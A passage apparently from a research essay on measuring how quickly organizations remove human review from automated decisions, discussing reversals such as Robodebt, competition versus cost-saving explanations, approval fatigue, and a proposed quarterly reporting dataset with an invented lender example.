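If organizations bring reviewers back after failures, that would count against the prediction that delegation seldom reverses. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) argues that people can't take back a role if doing so would require them to rebuild a model too large for them to learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who oversee automated systems for long periods lose the skills they need to step in. In contrast, *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a policy that continually adjusts an AI system's authority as evidence arrives, which would let the share of decisions made without human review fall after bad results.

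Australia's government restored human checks to Robodebt after about three years, so reversal is possible, but a welfare agency has no competitors that could take its customers. A better test would be whether several insurers or lenders brought reviewers back after costly errors and kept them while their competitors did not.

We can't tell from the automation share alone whether companies are automating because of competition or to save money. If software gets cheaper every year, companies will adopt it one after another as it becomes worthwhile for each, and the total can follow the same S-curve even if no company reacts to any other. Employees can also increase automation. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), workers delegate more than their employer would want because it saves them effort. The log-odds of automation have also risen steadily since 2018 in Berlin's tax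 offices, which don't compete for taxpayers.

The shape of the curve helps only a little. Young (2007), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows that contagion, social pressure and learning from others' results each produce a distinct pattern of acceleration in adoption, but cautions that analyzing these patterns can't replace good data on individual adopters. TikTok's six yearly data points are also far too few to measure acceleration.

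A more convincing test needs a change that affects some companies but not their rivals. For example, a state might force one large lender to have people review every refusal. If its competitors then restore some human review, but similar lenders in other states don't, the competitors were probably responding to their rival. If they change nothing, cost saving is the simpler explanation, though that result would also fit *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which companies ignore each other's rates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead propose checking whether profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits.

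### The minimum dataset

To settle the rate, each organization would need to publish quarterly counts for each type of decision, split by outcome and grade of review, along with reviewer time and overrides. An invented lender's report for personal loans could be this short:

| Outcome | Human review | Decisions | Median review time | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | None | 6,000 | | |
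| Approved | Before the decision | 1,000 | 9 minutes | 150 |
| Refused | None | 500 | | |
| Refused | Before the decision | 2,500 | 12 seconds | 5 |

Software alone made 65% of these decisions, including 86% of approvals but only 17% of refusals. People reviewed the remaining refusals, but they spent 12 seconds on a typical one and overrode 0.2% of them (last two columns). If all those reviews were nominal, 90% of the lender's decisions had no effective review. Planted errors or blind second reviews of a small sample would show whether the reviews were nominal.

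The review column needs the full range of grades, from approval beforehand to no review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common three-level alternative in which people approve each decision, monitor the system and step in on exceptions, or set its goals and review overall results. Three levels are too coarse for counting, because a case that a person checks the next day and one that a person sees only after a complaint could both fall in the middle level.

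Data on review time should include the share of very short reviews as well as the median. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The median could be nine minutes even if hundreds of approvals at the end of a shift took five seconds each.

Each report should also list any changes in definitions. For one quarter after a change, the organization should publish figures under both the old and new definitions, so that analysts could measure how much the change shifted the figures instead of estimating it.

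With such data, estimating a usable rate would take about three years. If quarterly log-odds scatter around their trend by 0.1, twelve quarters of data would give the yearly slope to within about 0.08, which is precise enough to distinguish Berlin's 0.17 from no change. If the scatter is 0.3, similar to TikTok's, the margin of error after three years would be about 0.22. That would be too wide to detect a trend as slow as Berlin's, but it could still rule out a human share that halves every six weeks.
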